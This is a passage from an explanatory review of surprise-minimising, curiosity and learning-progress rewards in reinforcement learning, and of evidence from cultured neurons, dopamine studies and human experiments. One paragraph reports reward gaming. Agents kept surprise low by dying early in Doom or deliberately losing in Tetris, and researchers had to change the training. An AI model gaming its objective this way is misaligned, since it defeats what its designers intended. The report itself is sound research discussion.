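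3. The agent adds the new state to its record and refits the density.
4. After a batch of episodes, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. Each episode starts with a fresh record.

In Tetris, the density stores how often each of the board's 40 squares has been full. If a square has been empty nine times out of ten, leaving it empty adds ln 0.9 = −0.11 to the reward, and filling it adds ln 0.1 = −2.30.

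The reward for a given board changes as the record grows, so Berseth and colleagues add the density's parameters and the number of steps to the state. This adds only about 40 numbers, and it lets the agent plan for how its actions will change its expectations. For example, a robot that builds a shelter in changeable weather sees unfamiliar things at first, but the inside of the shelter soon becomes familiar and stays the same.

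The SMiRL agent played Tetris almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent trained on a penalty for losing. Clearing rows keeps the board looking much the same. In the shooting game Doom, SMiRL agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to keep its balance on a pedestal while objects hit it. Novelty-seeking agents, which Berseth and colleagues trained for comparison, piled up ever more varied patterns of blocks and jumped off the cliff. The games were simple, with Tetris pieces of only three squares, but the agents learned to play them without a score.

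The researchers had to adjust the training because agents could also keep surprise low by ending a game early. In Doom, agents learned to die as soon as possible and return to the familiar starting position, so the researchers made the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, agents could quickly stack the pieces into a single tower and lose, so they made a loss clear the board without ending the episode or erasing the record.

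Low surprise takes skill in Tetris because new pieces keep arriving, and a careless player soon faces a crowded, unfamiliar board. In a calm environment, nothing changes unless the agent acts, so it can do nothing. Berseth and colleagues measured this difference by comparing the entropy of the states that each kind of agent visited with that of an agent acting at random:

| Game | SMiRL agent | Novelty-seeking agent |
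|---|---|---|
| Doom (*DefendTheLine*) | −43.1 | −0.3 |
| Tetris | −11.9 | +1.5 |
| Berzerk | −2.9 | +17.2 |

Doom and Tetris produce on their own nearly all the variety a novelty seeker could want, and a skilled player can remove much of it. Berzerk has little disorder to remove, so a SMiRL agent has little to learn there.

In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) rewarded agents for low surprise in two small games. In one, butterflies moved about at random, and the agent learned to catch them, which stopped them from changing the picture. In the other, a static maze with a single exit, the agent learned to stand still.

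Even in a disruptive environment, an agent may need to explore before it can find somewhere calm. In another of Berseth and colleagues' games, enemies chase the agent through a house, and doors that move between episodes lead to a safe room. Under the best policy, the agent searches for the doors, which brings more surprise early on but much less later. With the SMiRL reward alone, the agent didn't explore enough to reach the safe room. It learned to reach it when the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places.

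### High error and the noisy television

Researchers often call a reward for prediction error "curiosity". An early problem was that a camera image contains many unpredictable details that don't matter. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent rewarded for every pixel it fails to predict could watch the leaves forever.

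Their solution uses two neural networks. The first reduces two successive images to sets of features and infers from them which action the agent took between the images. These features need not include anything that the agent doesn't affect and that doesn't affect the agent. The second network predicts the next image's features from the current features and the action. The reward is proportional to the squared error of that prediction.

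Pathak and colleagues tested this in a nine-room Doom map, where the agent's only other reward was 1 for finding a vest. An ordinary agent that explored by acting at random never learned to find the vest when it was 270 or 350 steps away. The curious agent learned to find it in every run at 270 steps and in two-thirds of runs at 350 steps, while an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels never did at 350. The curious agent still succeeded in every run at 270 steps when white noise covered 40% of the image.

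In Super Mario Bros., an agent with no reward except curiosity crossed more than 30% of the first level. It learned to kill or dodge enemies, probably because an agent that dies early sees only a small, familiar part of the game. It could not get past a pit that takes 15 to 20 key presses in the right order to cross. On another level, where the agent also got stuck, its reward fell almost to zero and its play deteriorated, which Pathak and colleagues compare to boredom.

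*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) extended the test to 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents received neither the score nor any signal that a game had ended. With features learned in Pathak's way, they scored higher than random play in about 75% of the Atari games. In some games, though, the curious agents did worse than random play. With more computing power, a Mario agent discovered 11 levels. When curiosity controlled both players in Pong, the rallies eventually grew so long that the game software broke down. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in games because designers lead players from one new thing to the next.

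In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) replaced the next image with an easier prediction target. Their agent predicts the output of a second network with random, fixed parameters, and the prediction error is largest for images unlike those the agent has seen. To their knowledge, the agent was the first to beat average human play at *Montezuma's Revenge*, which had been notoriously hard for reinforcement learning, without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

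All rewards for surprise at the next observation share a weakness, which Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of artificial curiosity, illustrated with a television showing white noise. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, express it as a formula for an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

expected surprise = expected information gain + irreducible noise

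The information gain fades as the agent learns how the world works, but the noise doesn't. If a screen shows the result of a fair coin toss at every step, the agent receives a reward of 0.69 per step for as long as it watches.

Burda and colleagues put such a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Pathak's features do little to filter out the picture here, because the agent's own action affects it. Learning became drastically slower, but with enough training some agents still reached the goal consistently. The agents also received a reward for reaching the goal, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent driven only by curiosity would get away from the television.

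A perfect learner can fall into the same trap. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine or keep a display on. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off the display, which shows random digits and colours generated by a rule the agent already knows. Viteri and colleagues prove that, with any discount rate between 0 and 1, an agent that maximises its surprise keeps the display on and never inspects the machine.

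### Too little exploration

Abram Demski argued that the success of curiosity counts against Worley's theory that people value low prediction error. Reinforcement learning researchers have found it useful to reward agents for entering unpredictable states, the opposite of penalising error. Demski thought evolution might have done the same and was unlikely to have done the reverse. An agent penalised for error still has some reason to learn, since knowledge helps it avoid later surprises, but less than an agent rewarded for unpredictability. Demski therefore expected the penalised agent to explore too little.

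The haunted house experiment supports Demski's argument, since the agent needed a bonus for novelty even to become good at avoiding surprise. Tetris limits the argument, because surprises happen there without the agent seeking them, and the agents that sought more of them played worse. Rewards for low surprise and for curiosity can also work together, because SMiRL measures surprise against the current episode and curiosity measures it against everything the agent has experienced. When Berseth and colleagues combined the two, their humanoid walked better on a treadmill and stayed on it longer.

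Demski added that any experienced agent seems to like predictability, because it keeps returning to what it has found to be good. Someone who eats the same few dishes may simply like those dishes. Worley answered that surprise is bad in itself, but that some of the brain's control systems may expect surprise and send a positive signal when it comes. On this account, a taste for surprise is one more set point, which the theory alone can't predict.

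### Seeking and avoiding surprise

Since each reward fails where the other succeeds, Hugessen and colleagues let their agent switch between them. Before each episode, a simple learning algorithm called a bandit decides whether surprise will count as a reward or a penalty. The bandit's score increases as the entropy of the visited states moves further above or below that of a random agent. A large difference indicates that the agent has some control over how surprising its world is.

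The bandit settled on seeking surprise in the maze, where the agent found the exit, and on avoiding surprise in Tetris, where the agent survived. It also settled on avoiding surprise on a large map with butterflies, and the agent caught more than half of them. But on a small map it settled on seeking surprise, so the agent learned to avoid butterflies that even a random agent mostly caught. In simplified versions of *Space Invaders* and *Seaquest*, agents trained on the score had about the same entropy as random ones, so control over surprise was little help in playing well.

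Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, object that switching changes the reward while the environment stays the same, which makes learning harder. They propose a single reward:

information gain − λ × irreducible noise

where λ sets how strongly the agent avoids noise. With λ = 0.5, a new room that offers one bit of information is worth 1, a blank wall is worth 0, and a television with one bit of noise is worth −0.5. The agent explores the room first. Once it knows the room, the room is worth 0 as well, and the agent only has a reason to avoid the television. In practice, the method estimates information gain from how often the agent has tried each action in each situation, and holds the reward fixed for a period before updating it. Furutanpey and Dustdar present it mainly as theory, with tests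 in small versions of the maze and butterfly games.

Other recent work also tries to separate learnable uncertainty from noise. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that bonuses which mix the two may never fade, and can then pull the trained policy away from the best one for the task. *Wonder Wins Ways* (2025) rewards groups of agents for informative observations in noisy environments. Raw prediction error is still used, however. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) adds it and a measure of novelty to the task reward, and uses the same sum to choose which past experiences the agent replays.

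### Falling error

In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for improvements in its predictions, which researchers now call learning progress. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues later built an agent that seeks out situations where it expects its error to fall. Gershman credits this work with the insight that improvement makes a better reward than the current level of error, since rewarding high error can trap an agent wherever the world is most unpredictable.

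The simplest version rewards the fall from one step to the next. Without discounting, the falls over four steps add up to

(e₀ − e₁) + (e₁ − e₂) + (e₂ − e₃) = e₀ − e₃

Every error in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last errors count:

| Errors | Sum of falls | Sum of minus the error |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 4, 4, 4, 0 | 4 | −12 |
| 4, 0, 4, 0 | 4 | −8 |

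The penalty on error favours the first path, where the error disappears soonest, but the sum of falls is the same for all three. The sums are equal only because a rise counts as a negative fall. If the designer ignored rises, the last path would earn 8, and the agent would have a reason to raise its error in order to lower it again.

Discounting breaks the tie. If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the errors stay within some limit, the discounted falls add up to

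(e₀ − e₁) + γ(e₁ − e₂) + γ²(e₂ − e₃) + … = e₀ − (1 − γ)(e₁ + γe₂ + γ²e₃ + …)

The last bracket is the discounted total of future errors. The agent can't change e₀, and 1 − γ is a positive constant, so the policy that maximises the discounted reward for falling error also minimises the discounted penalty for error. With γ = 0.9 and no error after the steps shown, the discounted reward is 4 for the first path in the table and 3.24 for the second. The discounted penalties from e₁ onwards are 0 and 7.6, and multiplying their difference by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives the 0.76 difference in reward.

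The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin used the same mathematics in their 2014 theory of how reward keeps the body stable. They define an animal's drive as the distance between its body's state and a set point, and its reward as the reduction in drive. An animal that is three units short of water gets a reward of 2 for drinking two units, while an animal that needs no water gets −2 for drinking the same amount. An animal that maximises its discounted reward therefore keeps its discounted drive as low as possible.

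The discount also explains why such an animal shouldn't make itself thirsty for the pleasure of drinking. If it lets itself run three units short and then drinks three, it loses 3 and gains 3, so without discounting its total reward is zero. With γ = 0.9, the later gain counts as only 2.7, so the total is −0.3.

For an agent with no set point, the same result brings back the dark-room problem. The table of the wall, television and room counted only the falls in error after the agent arrived. If the agent starts at the wall and walks into the new room, its errors are 0, 4, 2, 1 and 0. Its reward is −4 on entering and then 2, 1 and 1, which adds up to zero without discounting and −0.66 with γ = 0.9. Staying at the wall gives a total of zero, so the agent does better to stay there when future rewards are discounted.

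Learning progress, as Schmidhuber defined it, avoids this by testing the model twice on the same observation, before and after learning from it:

reward = ln p(o) after learning − ln p(o) before learning

If the agent's model gave something in the new room a probability of 0.25 before learning and 0.5 afterwards, the agent receives a reward of 0.69. It receives nothing at the wall or the television, because its model already has the correct probabilities there and doesn't improve. The agent is no longer penalised for entering the room, so it has a reason to go.

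In *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), agents explored efficiently when rewarded for either surprise or a form of learning progress, and surprise worked especially well. But surprise guides exploration well wherever there is little noise, so this result isn't strong evidence against learning progress.

Measuring learning progress also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to update its model and test it again at every step. Elmoznino and colleagues studied whether a sequence model that learns from its context, without changing its parameters, could do this with less computation. They proved that, in general, no reward computed from a finite number of the model's predictions is guaranteed to equal the information gain on average. A good approximation is possible when each result depends on the agent's action and the unknown facts but not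 on the previous state, as in many scientific experiments.

A similar summing result holds for information gain, because the expected gains add up to the expected fall in uncertainty. Viteri and colleagues' agent starts with two bits of uncertainty about the alarm. Watching for long enough removes all of it on average, so without discounting, the total expected gain is two bits whether or not the agent inspects the machine. With any discount rate below 1, the agent does better by inspecting first.

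The result doesn't hold for every measure of learning. In another of Viteri and colleagues' examples, an agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or three of them one after another and never the fourth. If the reward for each step is the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities, learning all four at once earns 1.875. Learning three in turn earns 1 each time, or 3 in total, so the agent chooses to learn only three.

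### Rewarding better-than-expected outcomes

Gershman's subjective function, the endogenous objective by which his agent chooses its goals, applies the same cancellation to reward prediction errors. Let V̂(s) be the agent's estimate of a state's value for a given goal, and let Rₜ be the reward in the state at step t. The error is

δₜ = Rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

Each error adds the discounted estimate for the next state, and the next error subtracts it again. If the estimates stay fixed and bounded while the agent adds up the errors, only the first one remains:

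δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = (R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …) − V̂(s₀)

On average, the rewards in the bracket add up to the true value of the starting state, so the expected sum of errors is V(s₀) − V̂(s₀), the true value minus the estimate. For a single goal, the estimate is a constant, and the agent chooses the same actions as one that maximises reward. It behaves differently when it chooses between goals:

| Goal | True value if pursued well | Agent's estimate | Expected sum of errors |
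|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Out of reach | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Within reach but not yet learned | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Overrated | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The agent picks the third goal. As it learns, its estimate rises towards 0.7 and the score falls to zero, so it moves on. A reward maximiser that had solved a maze would stay at the exit or keep repeating the route if that continued to bring reward, but Gershman's agent would leave because the maze is "played out". The sign of the error also matters. An agent rewarded for errors of either sign could choose the overrated goal, because a disappointment would bring as much reward as a pleasant surprise.

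In practice, the agent doesn't know the true values. If V̂ is its only guess, it expects every error to be zero, so it needs a separate estimate of how far off its guesses are likely to be. Gershman acknowledges that the proposal isn't yet a practical algorithm. He also describes a version that gives some weight to ordinary value, so that the agent doesn't forget what its mastered goals are worth. With a weight of 0.1 on value and 0.9 on the expected errors, the mastered goal scores 0.09 and the unlearned one 0.43, so the agent returns to old goals only when it has little left to learn.

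## Evidence from neurons, animals and people

The designer of an artificial agent decides whether prediction error counts for or against an action, but researchers have to infer a mouse's reward function from its behaviour and neural activity. An animal that treats error as a penalty will give something up to avoid it, and one that seeks error will give something up to get it. If error is only a teaching signal, it changes what the animal later predicts or does, but the animal doesn't care whether it occurs.

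### Neurons that learned to play Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, looked for evidence that prediction error acts as a penalty in cultured nerve cells. They grew cortical neurons, some from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells, on chips whose electrodes can stimulate and record from cells. Their system, DishBrain, connected each culture to a simple version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position, and the neurons' activity in other regions of the chip moved a paddle up or down.

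The cultures received no food or drug for playing well. They received only electrical feedback, which Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, describe in more detail:

| | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Place | All eight electrodes at once | Random sites among the eight |
| Frequency | 100 Hz | 5 Hz, with random timing |
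| Duration | 0.1 seconds | 4 seconds, then a pause |
| Voltage | 75 mV | 150 mV |
| The ball | Carries on | Restarts in a random direction |

If neurons act to keep their input predictable, they should learn to hit the ball. Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute session with the last 15, using 138 sessions with 11 human cultures and 101 sessions with 9 mouse cultures. The controls were chips without cells, a simulated paddle that moved at random, and cultures that moved the paddle but received no signals about the ball. Only the human and mouse cultures that received the signals had longer rallies later in the session, and by then their rallies were longer than those of every control group.

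The test statistics were t = 10.44 for the human cultures and 6.15 for the mouse cultures. Dividing each by the square root of the number of sessions gives rough effect sizes of 0.9 and 0.6 standard deviations. These figures treat sessions as independent, but each culture played many of them, so the evidence is weaker than the session counts suggest. The human cultures also began worse than the chips without cells, so part of their gain was catching up. The learning didn't clearly last from day to day, and the cultures seemed to start over each session.

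A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual stimulation, others received silence after hits and misses, and for the rest the ball bounced back after a miss and play continued. Only the first group improved significantly during a session. The silence group did not, but it outperformed the no-feedback group in the last 15 minutes.

Kagan and colleagues suggest that the cultures still learned something when silence followed a miss because the ball then restarted in a random direction, which made a miss less predictable than a continuing rally. But they also measured how disordered the cultures' own firing was, as a rough stand-in for surprise. Relative to the amount of firing, disorder was higher after silence than after random stimulation, even though the cultures learned less with silence. If that disorder were the penalty, they should have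 learned at least as much with silence. Kagan and colleagues accept that disorder inside a culture need not match the unpredictability of its input, and say that their results are not conclusive.

The feedback for a miss differed from the feedback for a hit in voltage, frequency and duration as well as predictability, so a simpler explanation is also possible. The neurons may respond to one kind of pulse as a reward and to the other as a punishment, and would do so even if both were perfectly regular. Kagan and colleagues mention that fast, regular stimulation may stabilise the connections between neurons while random stimulation disrupts them. Activity that led to hits would then persist and activity that led to misses would not, without any neuron predicting anything.

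A direct test would stimulate every culture at the same voltage, frequency and duration after each miss, but use an identical pattern each time for some cultures and a new random pattern each time for others. If unpredictability is the penalty, only the second group should learn to avoid misses. Neither Kagan and colleagues nor Khajehnejad and colleagues made this comparison.

*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023) shows that the penalty could work in principle. Its simulated player learned that missing the ball led to states with unpredictable outcomes, and it avoided those states because their expected free energy was high. The paper stresses that nobody rewarded the player. But the player chose actions to keep expected free energy low, and the negative of expected free energy is a reward in the formal sense. The simulation therefore gives a possible mechanism for the culture's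 behaviour, but it doesn't show that the culture uses this mechanism or that a reward account would fail.

Most of the public dispute was about terminology. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), 30 researchers objected to the claim that a layer of neurons had displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied that they had defined "sentience" technically, as responsiveness to sensory impressions, and proposed that papers should include glossaries. The exchange did not settle the role of unpredictability.

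Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre that the work was robust but its results were unsurprising, because networks of neurons are known to adapt to electrical input. According to Scientific American, Steve Potter and colleagues had already reported goal-directed learning in cultured rat neurons in 2008.

Khajehnejad and colleagues later compared the cultures with three deep reinforcement learning algorithms. A culture plays about 70 rallies in 20 minutes, so each algorithm also got 70. The cultures had longer rallies than the algorithms in the last 15 minutes, whether the algorithms saw the whole screen or only a few numbers describing the ball. On other measures, such as the share of long rallies, most differences were not significant.

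Seventy rallies is very little practice for such algorithms, and the researchers say that one choice in how they presented the screen noticeably lowered the algorithms' scores. The result suggests that the cultures learn from few attempts. It doesn't show that they learn without reward, because they could be using a different and faster form of reinforcement learning.

### Dopamine and surprises about neutral events

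The error signal in whole animals is much better studied. Many dopamine neurons fire more when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse, which fits the reward prediction error. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* tested this signal with two gambles that paid the same amount of liquid on average. The first gave 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and the second gave 0.1 or 1.2 ml. The researchers fed the animals' dopamine responses into a standard learning model, which came to assign a higher value to the second gamble, matching the animals' choices. The dopamine signal therefore reflected how much the animals valued each amount, as well as its volume.

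Learning from this signal makes the errors smaller, and the computer scientist Aapo Hyvärinen notes in *Frustration due to reward prediction error* that some reinforcement learning algorithms work simply by minimising reward prediction error. This does not establish the equivalence between reward and low error that the argument needs, because the error is separate from the reward itself. An outcome can bring its full reward without any error, as with the meal that arrives exactly as expected.

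*Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020) reviews newer theories in which dopamine also signals the size of an error regardless of its sign, and helps the brain learn which events go together. Until recently, researchers did not expect a surprise to affect dopamine neurons if it made no difference to reward.

In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine while rats learned about cues that had nothing to do with food. Cue A always came before cue B, and cue C before cue D. At first, all four cues produced a burst of dopamine in two parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. The bursts shrank with repetition, faster for B and D, which the rats could predict, than for A and C, which they couldn't. The difference was clear in the first group of 14 rats (p = 0.0006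 in one of the two regions).

Familiarity alone could not explain this. In a second group of five rats, the researchers reversed the order without warning, and the responses to B and D returned at once. In a third group of six, they kept the order but swapped the partners, so that D followed A and B followed C. The responses returned again, so the signal depended on which cue the rats expected.

The rats also learned from the pairings. After the researchers paired B with food, the six rats with normal brain function went to the food port more during A than during C. Neither A nor C had ever come with food, so the rats must have remembered that A led to B.

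All this is consistent with the brain using prediction error to learn. Even Byrnes, in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, considers it uncontroversial that the cortex learns from errors in predicting its input. The rats could not choose whether to hear the cues, so the experiment doesn't show whether they liked or disliked surprise. If anything, a burst of dopamine would suggest they liked it, because dopamine usually strengthens the behaviour that came before it, whereas a penalty on error would need to weaken that behaviour.

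### An error that teaches without rewarding

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) tested whether animals seek or avoid action prediction errors. An action prediction error is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it predicted that action. Suppose a mouse hears a high tone and turns left, which it had predicted with a probability of 0.2. The error is 0.8. If the mouse corrects half of each error, its prediction rises to 0.6, and turning left the next time it hears the tone produces an error of 0.4. If stronger predictions also make an action more likely, the mouse forms a habit, whether or not turning left benefits it.

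Mice had to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when they moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and the rise shrank as they learned the task. When the researchers replaced the familiar tones with white noise, the same movement produced a larger response (p = 0.01, six mice). Giving a larger or smaller reward than usual made no significant difference.

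The researchers then used light to trigger dopamine release in this region as the mice made particular choices. Over a session, the mice became more likely to repeat those choices. The effect was significant at both the lower light power (10 mice, p = 0.018) and the higher one (7 mice, p < 0.001). The stimulation did not affect the choice the mouse was making at the time, only later ones.

Greenstreet and colleagues tested whether the stimulation felt good or bad to the mice by making it depend on where the mice were. The mice neither sought nor avoided it. In a separate free-choice test, mice came to prefer a port where the researchers stimulated dopamine in the ventral striatum, where dopamine signals reward prediction errors. They developed no such preference when the stimulation was in the tail of the striatum.

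This is strong evidence that a brain can learn from a prediction error without treating it as a reward or a penalty. But it concerns only one kind of error in one region, where other dopamine signals respond to threats such as puffs of air. Greenstreet and colleagues think that separate groups of neurons may carry the error and threat signals.

Their computer model shows why a brain would need reward as well. A habit system that learned only from action prediction errors never mastered the task on its own, because it began by going left and right equally often and strengthened both habits. A system that learned from reward succeeded alone, but it learned faster with the habit system added. Once reward had made correct choices common, the habit system made them more reliable. The mice fitted this pattern. Blocking the tail of the striatum had little effect on beginners but increasingly affected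 mice that chose correctly more than 65% of the time.

Dopamine therefore has several roles, roughly as the philosophers Matteo Colombo and Cory Wright argued in *Explanatory Pluralism* (2017). They reviewed the theories that dopamine carries pleasure, makes things desirable or signals reward prediction errors. They concluded that the evidence supports several explanations and gives no special support to the claim that free energy unifies them.

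*Dopamine, Reward Learning, and Active Inference* (2015), by Thomas FitzGerald, Raymond Dolan and Karl Friston, proposes that dopamine encodes how confident an animal is in its beliefs about what to do. Their simulations produced dopamine responses like those in conditioning experiments, and reproduced the finding that a loss of dopamine can impair performance without impairing learning. These results show that active inference can accommodate the data, but they don't answer Colombo and Wright's objection to grand unification, because reward theories can account for many of the same responses and the simulated animals still need preferred outcomes.

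### Uncertainty, boredom and curiosity

People seem to dislike some kinds of unpredictability. In *Computations of Uncertainty Mediate Acute Stress Responses in Humans* (2016), Archy de Berker and colleagues had 45 volunteers play a game of guessing whether a snake was hiding under a rock. Whenever there was a snake, the player received a painful shock on the hand, even after guessing correctly. The odds for each rock changed over time, so players had to keep learning them.

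Players' stress was highest when the chance of a shock was 50%, and lower when a shock was nearly certain. Their stress ratings, sweating and pupil size all followed their uncertainty about the shock. A penalty on expected surprise would also peak at 50%. Expected surprise is 0.69 nats when the chance of a shock is 50% but only 0.33 when it is 90%, even though the higher chance brings almost twice as many shocks.

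This is the best evidence in people that prediction error acts as a penalty. But the players were uncertain about pain, so the result may not extend to uncertainty about something harmless, such as the next card in a pack. They also couldn't accept extra shocks in exchange for certainty, so we can't tell from their stress how much they would give up to avoid surprise. The stress may even have helped them prepare, since the players whose stress followed the uncertainty most closely also guessed better.

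People can also find it unpleasant when nothing uncertain is happening. In *Just Think* (2014), Timothy Wilson and colleagues left people alone for 15 minutes in a bare room where they could only think or press a button that gave them an electric shock. Everyone in the analysis had tried the shock beforehand and said they would pay to avoid it. Even so, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women gave themselves at least one shock, and one man pressed the button 190 times.

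The bare room is close to a real dark room, and an agent that only minimised prediction error would have sat still. The experiment shows that low error was not enough to keep many participants content, and that some preferred a predictable pain to more time sitting still. It doesn't show that people seek error, because the participants knew what the shock felt like and decided when it came, so it hardly surprised them.

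Studies of attention and curiosity provide evidence that people seek prediction error, usually in moderate amounts. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Celeste Kidd, Steven Piantadosi and Richard Aslin (2012) showed seven- and eight-month-old infants sequences of events on a screen and calculated how surprising each event was. The infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising. Looking longer isn't the same as feeling pleasure, but neither a simple penalty on error nor a simple reward for it would produce this pattern.

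Infants' preference for moderate surprise might be a preference for learning, because they can often learn most from moderately surprising things. To separate the two, Alexandr Ten and colleagues (2021), in *Humans Monitor Learning Progress in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, let adults choose freely between guessing games of different difficulty, including a random one that nobody could improve at. The models that best explained people's choices included both how often they were right and how fast they were improving. As with the noisy television, only someone rewarded for high error would prefer the random game.

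### Feeling better as error falls

If people like improvement, pleasure itself may depend on how fast error is falling. *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* (Mateus Joffily and Giorgio Coricelli, 2013) defines how good or bad a feeling is as the negative of the rate of change of free energy. By this definition, someone whose free energy falls from 10 to 6 feels good, and someone whose free energy rises from 1 to 3 feels bad, even though the second person has less of it throughout. Sander Van de Cruys developed a similar theory in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind* (2017).

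If people feel good when prediction error is falling and bad when it is rising, that explains why an easy, familiar task can be dull and why solving a puzzle is satisfying. The simplest version of this theory has trouble with steady states. If a patient's pain stays at 7 for an hour while her body's set point is 2, her error isn't changing, so she should feel neither good nor bad. In *The Feeling of Grip* (2019), Julian Kiverstein, Mark Miller and Erik Rietveld compare the rate at which error falls with the rate the person expected. A patient who expected relief and got none would then feel bad. But if she had stopped expecting relief, the theory would need some other expectation that never adapts to explain why she still feels bad, and that expectation is again a set point.

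In *A Computational and Neural Model of Momentary Subjective Well-Being* (2014), Robb Rutledge and colleagues had 26 people choose between safe amounts of money and gambles, and repeatedly asked them how happy they were. Their happiness depended on recent expectations and on whether outcomes had been better or worse than expected, with older outcomes counting for less. It did not depend on how much they had earned overall. The same pattern appeared in 18,420 people who did a version of the task on their phones.

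These data are about reward errors, and they are hard to explain with any theory in which sensory error alone determines feeling. Suppose a gamble pays £10 or nothing with equal odds, so the player expects £5 on average. Both outcomes differ from that expectation by £5 and have a surprise of 0.69 nats, but winning makes the player happier and losing makes them less happy. A defender of such a theory can reply that the player has a prior preference for winning, but then the error is again the distance from a goal.

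Hyvärinen's theory of suffering starts from reward errors of this kind. He defines reward loss as the expected reward minus the reward obtained, or zero if the agent gets more than it expected. A cleaning robot that expects five units of dust and finds two has a loss of three. Bad news can also cause frustration before any reward is due, as when the robot finds the door to a dusty room locked. On this account, an agent that predicts nothing cannot be frustrated, and some frustration may be unavoidable for any agent that learns.

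Hyvärinen also suggests, more speculatively, that almost any prediction error may involve some suffering. If so, the error would itself be felt as a penalty. The stress of an uncertain shock fits this idea, but a pleasant surprise does not, and his own chapter links better-than-expected outcomes to pleasure. The idea could still hold if each error hurt a little and the pleasure of a good surprise outweighed the hurt. Testing that would require comparing an expected win with an unexpected one of the same size, and Rutledge's players were happier after the unexpected one. The mice in Greenstreet's experiment showed no dislike of an artificial error signal, which is a further difficulty for the idea.

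### When a goal turns a picture into a reward

People can also find an outcome rewarding only because they are trying to bring it about. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, Samuel McDougle and colleagues (2022) used abstract pictures that participants had never seen before, and told them which picture was the goal. Participants then chose between options and saw either the goal picture or a different one. They learned to choose the options that tended to produce the goal picture, much as they learned from points in another part of the experiment. Brain scans showed reward-like responses to the goal pictures in circuits that involve dopamine.

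A picture was rewarding only because the experimenters had named it as the goal. If they had named the other picture, the same image would have counted as a failure. This is good evidence for self-constructed reward and resembles the lower level of Gershman's framework.

One could still describe the participants as having a fixed reward for doing what the experimenter asked, with the current goal added to the state. The experimenters also chose the goals, so the study shows that people can adopt a goal and learn from it, but not how they form their own. Even so, it separates reward from sensory surprise unusually well, because only the goal picture worked as a reward even though both pictures were equally unfamiliar.
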